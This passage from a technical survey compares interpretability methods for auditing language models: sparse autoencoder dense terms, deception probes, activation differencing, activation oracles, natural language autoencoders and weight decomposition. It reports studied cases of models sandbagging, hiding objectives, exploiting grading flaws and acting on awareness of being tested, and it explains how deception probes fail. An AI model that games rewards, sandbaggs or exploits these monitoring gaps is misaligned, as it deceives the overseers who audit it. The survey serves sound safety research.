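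### Reading the dense term

A dense term usually determines a subspace but not the variables inside it. In the regional model, rotating the axes of $W_k$ doesn't change the distribution of activations, so Shafran and colleagues interpret the subspace as a whole. The linear path in the toy model has the same problem. Replacing $u_1$ and $u_2$ with any other pair of perpendicular directions in the plane gives the same $P$, so $P$ can't show which directions the model uses. Paulo and colleagues suggest analysing the skip matrix by its singular values, but in the toy model both singular values are 1, which leaves the axes undetermined.

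A dense term could make an audit harder, because the dense latents that a plain SAE would list are moved into a separate linear path. If one of the two dense variables tracked the model's persona, the reconstruction would be exact, but the latents would show no trace of the persona. Auditors would have to examine the path separately, for example by training linear probes on it or by changing its values and watching how the model's behavior changes. That is still easier than searching an ordinary reconstruction error, because a rank-two path has only two numbers per token, while the error in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304.

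## Methods that do not assume sparsity

Several methods for reading a language model's internal state work whether or not that state is a sum of a few dictionary entries. Linear probes find a dense variable as easily as a sparse one, but only if someone has labelled examples of it. Comparing a model with its earlier version reveals constant shifts that an SAE's biases can hide. Other methods describe activations in words, or decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. An unknown code that varies in many dimensions at once remains hard for all of these methods.

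### Linear probes

A linear probe scores an activation $x$ by $w \cdot x + b$. Logistic regression fits $w$ and $b$ so that the scores separate two sets of labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. A weighted sum of 50 dense variables is still a single direction, so a probe with the right labels can read it.

A simpler method subtracts the average activation of one class from the average of the other. The result often points in a different direction from a probe's weights, because a probe can cancel out unrelated dense variables. Suppose $y$ is 1 for deceptive answers and $-1$ for honest ones, $n$ is an unrelated, normally distributed variable with a standard deviation of 3, and the activation is $(y + n,\; n)$. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$. Scoring activations along this direction gives a multiple of $y + n$, with an AUC of only 0.68. A probe can learn the weights $(1,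 -1)$, which cancel $n$ and recover $y$ exactly.

The difference of means is better for steering than the probe's direction. Adding $(2, 0)$ turns an honest activation into the deceptive one with the same $n$. Adding $(1, -1)$ changes the probe's score by just as much but also lowers $n$ by 1. A reader commenting on the SAE experiments of Smith and colleagues described this pattern from earlier work, where probes classified well but their directions were useless for steering, while differences of means worked for both.

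Probes can do very well on questions that matter for safety, as Smith and colleagues' probe for harmful intent did. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained deception probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that such probes reach an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stressed that their probes were not yet robust, according to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026).

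*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) examines one way such probes fail. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations during role-play and tested it on three other kinds of deception. The AUC was 0.87 when the model confirmed an earlier account of insider trading, 0.71 when it wrote a report about the trading, and 0.61 for sandbagging. Separate probes trained on each new setting reached 0.87 to 0.95 using only the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, so those components contained the information needed to detect the other kinds of deception. The role-play probe had learned a direction that worked mainly for role-play.

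Yoo and Skapars then built a smaller set of components one at a time, each time adding the one that most improved the AUC in the new setting. With 14 or 15 components on average, a probe still trained only on role-play reached an AUC of 0.93 on the reports and 0.83 on sandbagging. Choosing the same number of components by variance did far worse in both settings, so a direction's variance is a poor predictor of whether it transfers.

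This search needs labels from the new setting, which an auditor may not have. As a substitute, a language model read the highest and lowest examples for each component and rated how well the contrast between them would generalize. Using the 19 top-rated components raised the AUC to 0.88 on the reports but only to 0.66 on sandbagging. These results don't show that deception is encoded in 15 dimensions, because the probe still combines the components into one direction. Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the model uses that direction.

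A probe can even tend to rank examples in the wrong order. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites experiments in which the average AUC outside the training domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that did not target the probe. Guessing would give 0.5.

A small model shows how this can happen. Let $t$ be the true answer to a yes-or-no question and $r$ the answer the model is about to give, each written as 1 or $-1$, and let

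$$x = a\,t\,u + b\,r\,v$$

with perpendicular unit directions $u$ and $v$. If every training example is honest, then $r = t$ and the difference of means points along $au + bv$. When the model lies, $r = -t$, and the score along that direction becomes $t(a^2 - b^2)$. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the detector gets every lie exactly backwards. Adding lies to the training data makes $t$ and $r$ vary separately, so a probe can learn $u$ alone. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on compliant contexts scored near zero at the final layer, and probes trained on compliant and deceptive contexts together reached an AUC of 1.

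Perfect transfer can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography had an AUC of 1 even on lies about science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and all the lies followed one template, so the probe may have learned the template rather than dishonesty. Deception probes also responded to a superficial habit in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, where they falsely flagged harmless models trained to overuse double negatives.

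The labels cause all these failures, not density. Better labels are sometimes hard to get even in principle. Marks gives the example of a model that might report either what it believes or what it thinks a human believes. To tell which it is doing, researchers need cases where the human is wrong, and people are worst at labelling those cases. He thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in problems like this one. Another commenter doubts that such problems would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

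### Comparing two versions of a model

Someone who has a model and the version it was fine-tuned from can look for changes without any labels. Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts, subtracted the activations at the middle layer, and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five tokens:

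$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

The averaging determines what this method can see. Suppose fine-tuning made three changes along three separate directions:

| Change made by fine-tuning | Average over 10,000 texts | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A shift of 1 on every text | 1 | 0 |
| A feature with value 10 on 1% of texts | 0.1 | 0.99 |
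| A dense variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | about 0.01 in size | 1 |

The average keeps the constant shift, shrinks the rare feature and almost erases the dense variable, whose positive and negative values cancel. The method is therefore best at finding a constant shift, which an SAE trained on the changed model can miss because its biases can absorb it. Principal component analysis of the differences would find the dense variable, but would miss the constant shift if it subtracted the mean first.

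Minder and colleagues used two standard tools to turn the average difference into a list of words. One treats the vector as the model's final state and reads off the next token, and the other inserts the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever the vector represents. They also added the vector to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. The tools turned its difference vector into the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the vector, the model's response to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist included "a cozy cat coffee".

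An agent based on GPT-5 then used these results to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had been trained for. It identified the general topic for 91% of them after at most five exchanges with each model, and for 82% without any. An agent without the difference vectors identified the topic for 39% with 50 exchanges. The first agent identified specific details, such as the false facts a model had learned, for 30% of models, compared with 1% for the second.

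The shift also affects behaviour. Minder and colleagues replaced the tuned model's value along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value on the same text:

$$h \leftarrow h^{\text{tuned}} + \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}\left(h^{\text{original}} - h^{\text{tuned}}\right)$$

Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of the three, as one would expect if the models had overfitted. Every training document was about the same subject, so a model could predict the training data better by always assuming that subject.

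That explanation also predicts when the method fails. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer rose above the level for naming the general topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. The 91% is therefore better evidence about narrowly trained test models than about a commercial model with a hidden flaw, and such test models probably make other audit methods look better than they are, too.

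### Activation oracles

A list of words describes a vector only crudely, so some researchers instead train a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples covering three tasks: answering questions about hidden instructions given to the model that produced the activations, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the tokens whose activations were supplied.

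To insert an activation $v$, they add it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token, after rescaling it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

This makes vectors from different sources comparable, but it discards the length of $v$, so an oracle can describe what changed but not how large the shift was.

The best test is whether an oracle can find something that isn't in the text. Each model in one set had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-based method. In another task, models followed encoded instructions they were trained not to reveal, and the oracle did only slightly better, at 59% compared with 52%.

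Oracles can also interpret the difference between two models' activations, although they were not trained on such differences. Given the differences for models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky investments or dangerous sports, an oracle helped an auditing agent identify the subject about as well as Minder and colleagues' tools did, without any adjustment for each model. Oracles can therefore pick up constant shifts in activations.

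The main weakness is reliability. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often give wrong answers, and rarely express uncertainty because their training doesn't reward it. The wording of a question can also bias the answer. An auditor who asks whether the model is hiding something may get a plausible story based more on the question than on the activation.

### Autoencoders that use English

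A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs $z$. The other, the reconstructor, has to recover the activation from that text alone. Training minimises

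$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructor. The design resembles an SAE with English in place of the list of active latents.

Both copies first learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be attending to at a given point in a text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions and penalizes it for drifting too far from its initial style. The share of variance explained rises from 30–40% after training on the summaries to 60–80% after reinforcement learning.

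An NLA may fail to describe a dense code because the model has no words for the code's variables. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, with the example of a model that cannot name the trigger of its own backdoor. The descriptions are long enough to convey a dense code. Conveying 50 independent normal variables with a loss of 20% of their variance takes at least $\tfrac12\log_2 5 \approx 1.16$ bits per variable, or 58 bits in all, and the several hundred tokens of a description can carry many times that.

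Constant shifts are a subtler problem. The variance is measured around the average activation, which the reconstructor can output without reading anything, so mentioning what never changes doesn't improve the reconstruction. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* describes an experiment in which a verbalizer was first taught to end every description with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. It was false, but a true sentence that never varied would have been just as useless for reconstruction.

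A model's belief that it is being tested, for example, can be constant throughout an audit and still vary across the NLA's training text, which is mostly ordinary documents. On 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, NLA descriptions indicated this belief in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never stated it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations, the NLA measure of this belief rose on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. An NLA can therefore detect a constant shift that was not part of the average it learned.

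NLAs also helped researchers find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model switched to it, which led the researchers to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

The most direct comparison with SAEs used a version of the model with a hidden objective from Marks's auditing game. Agents investigated it with different sets of tools, and succeeded if they discovered that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in its grading system. Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help, whichever other tools the agents had, because they had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea connecting them.

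The SAE may have missed a rare concept for lack of examples rather than because of density, since its training text did not include the documents that had taught the model about these flaws. The NLA's training text did not include them either, but the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation and so inherited its knowledge. The result also depended on the layer, as an NLA trained on a later layer described individual habits but not the connection between them.

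### Identifying without explaining

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that a description is true. Suppose a verbalizer writes that a state occurs on words like "sorry" and represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the right vector. In that case, the claim about softening bad news does not improve the reconstruction, and adding a false claim about the reader's social class would not increase the error unless its wording changed the reconstructed vector.

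They find support in the original paper. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the text, reconstruction worsened most if the claim was true, less if it was false but related, and least if it was unrelated. A score that measures closeness would produce this order. False claims also did not become rarer during training.

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* gives stronger evidence for this by comparing two NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B. One was trained in the normal way, and the other began with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The second explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims about the text were wrong. Most of the normal NLA's claims were also inaccurate, and its share of accurate claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

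Much of the reconstruction score seems to come from the last paragraph of each description, which usually quotes the current token correctly even when the rest is invented. An NLA trained with only that paragraph explained 67% of the variance. The larger NLA for Opus 4.6 explains less variance, but its claims are more accurate, with 64% of those about a text's general theme and 24% of those about details correct. Reconstruction scores are therefore a bad way to compare how trustworthy two NLAs are.

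Interventions provide better evidence. In one test, a system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows a state connected to the choice, but not necessarily a belief about rewards. A state that controls the choice is useful to an auditor whether or not it is a belief. Their objection is stronger for hidden objectives, where an auditor often has no independent way to check a description. Even the measure of test awareness might respond to artificial-looking prompts rather than to a belief about being tested.

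### Splitting the weights

The methods so far examine what a model represents. Parameter decomposition instead tries to identify which parts of its weights the model uses on each input. It assumes a different kind of sparsity, in which each input needs only a few of the model's mechanisms, but it allows some mechanisms to be needed by every input.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$. Each piece reads the input along one direction $v_c$ and writes along one direction $u_c$. A small network predicts how important piece $c$ is for input $x$, as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random factor

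$$m_c = g_c(x) + \left(1 - g_c(x)\right) r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

and requires the model's output to stay the same. A piece with importance 1 is left alone, and one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. A penalty on $\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$ pushes every importance down, so it stays high only where damaging the piece would change the output.

Dense variables cause much less trouble for weight decomposition than for an SAE. Suppose a layer copies two dense variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, so its weight matrix is the identity. An SAE-like dictionary could keep adding latents for narrower and narrower combinations of the two. In a weight decomposition, the pieces must add up to the original matrix, and two are enough, one for each variable. Both are needed on nearly every input, and splitting the matrix into three pieces would only raise the number needed to three.

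Bushnaq and colleagues tested their method on a toy model that compresses five features into two dimensions, after inserting an identity matrix into it. The method found seven components, one for each feature and two for the identity matrix. In a larger toy model with 100 inputs and 50 neurons, it split the neurons' incoming weights into a separate component for each input, but found that their outgoing weights act as a single 50-dimensional block. An earlier method had divided that block into 100 components, apparently because researchers had to choose in advance how many components could be active.

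When Bushnaq and colleagues set the sparsity penalty too high, however, their method also broke the dense block into about 100 parts, and the output became less accurate. With a suitable penalty, the method finds the mechanism but does not show what its 50 dimensions mean, because the directions inside the block are still arbitrary, as they are in an SAE's linear path. The method also treats the biases as one component that is always active, so it would not explain a constant shift stored there.

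All the tests used small networks whose mechanisms the researchers knew. Applying the method to a language model would require a further step that groups the pieces into mechanisms, since a mechanism can span several layers. It would probably also require a better predictor of importance, because the one in these tests handles each piece separately.

### Which combination covers which gap

| Method | Labels needed | Constant shifts | Many-dimensional codes | Causal test |
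|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe or difference of means | Yes | Only if the labels separate activations with and without the shift | One labelled direction at a time | Steering, preferably with the difference of means |
| Average activation difference | No, but needs the earlier model | Yes | No, unless the average itself shifts | Restore the earlier model's value |
| Activation oracle | Only for training the oracle | Yes, if given a difference vector | Only what it can put into words | Needs another method |
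| Natural language autoencoder | No | Only if absent from its training average | Only what it can put into words | Edit the description and steer |
| Parameter decomposition | No | Leaves biases unexplained | Yes, as a block, in toy models | Built into training |

When fine-tuning shifts a model's activations by a constant, a natural approach is to average the difference between activations before and after fine-tuning, then use an oracle to describe it. Restoring the original value along that difference shows whether the shift affects behaviour. This covers the case where an SAE's biases absorb the change, but it requires the model from before fine-tuning, which outside auditors often lack.

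For a variable that changes during a conversation, such as how far a model has drifted from its usual persona, an NLA can suggest what to look for. Researchers can then write conversations that vary the suspected variable separately from its likely confounders, train a probe on them, and steer the model along the difference of means. If the NLA's description was false, the probe should fail on new conversations or the steering should have the wrong effect. This is the independent check that Šekrst and Geld ask for, at least for variables that researchers can produce on purpose.

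A dense code with many dimensions is the hardest case. If fine-tuning introduced it, principal component analysis of the activation differences could find the subspace, and probes could read any variables inside it that someone has labeled. If it developed during the original training, there is no earlier model whose activations can be subtracted. An NLA might still describe parts of it, but parameter decomposition is the only method here designed to isolate such a mechanism as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues showed that it can do this only in toy models.
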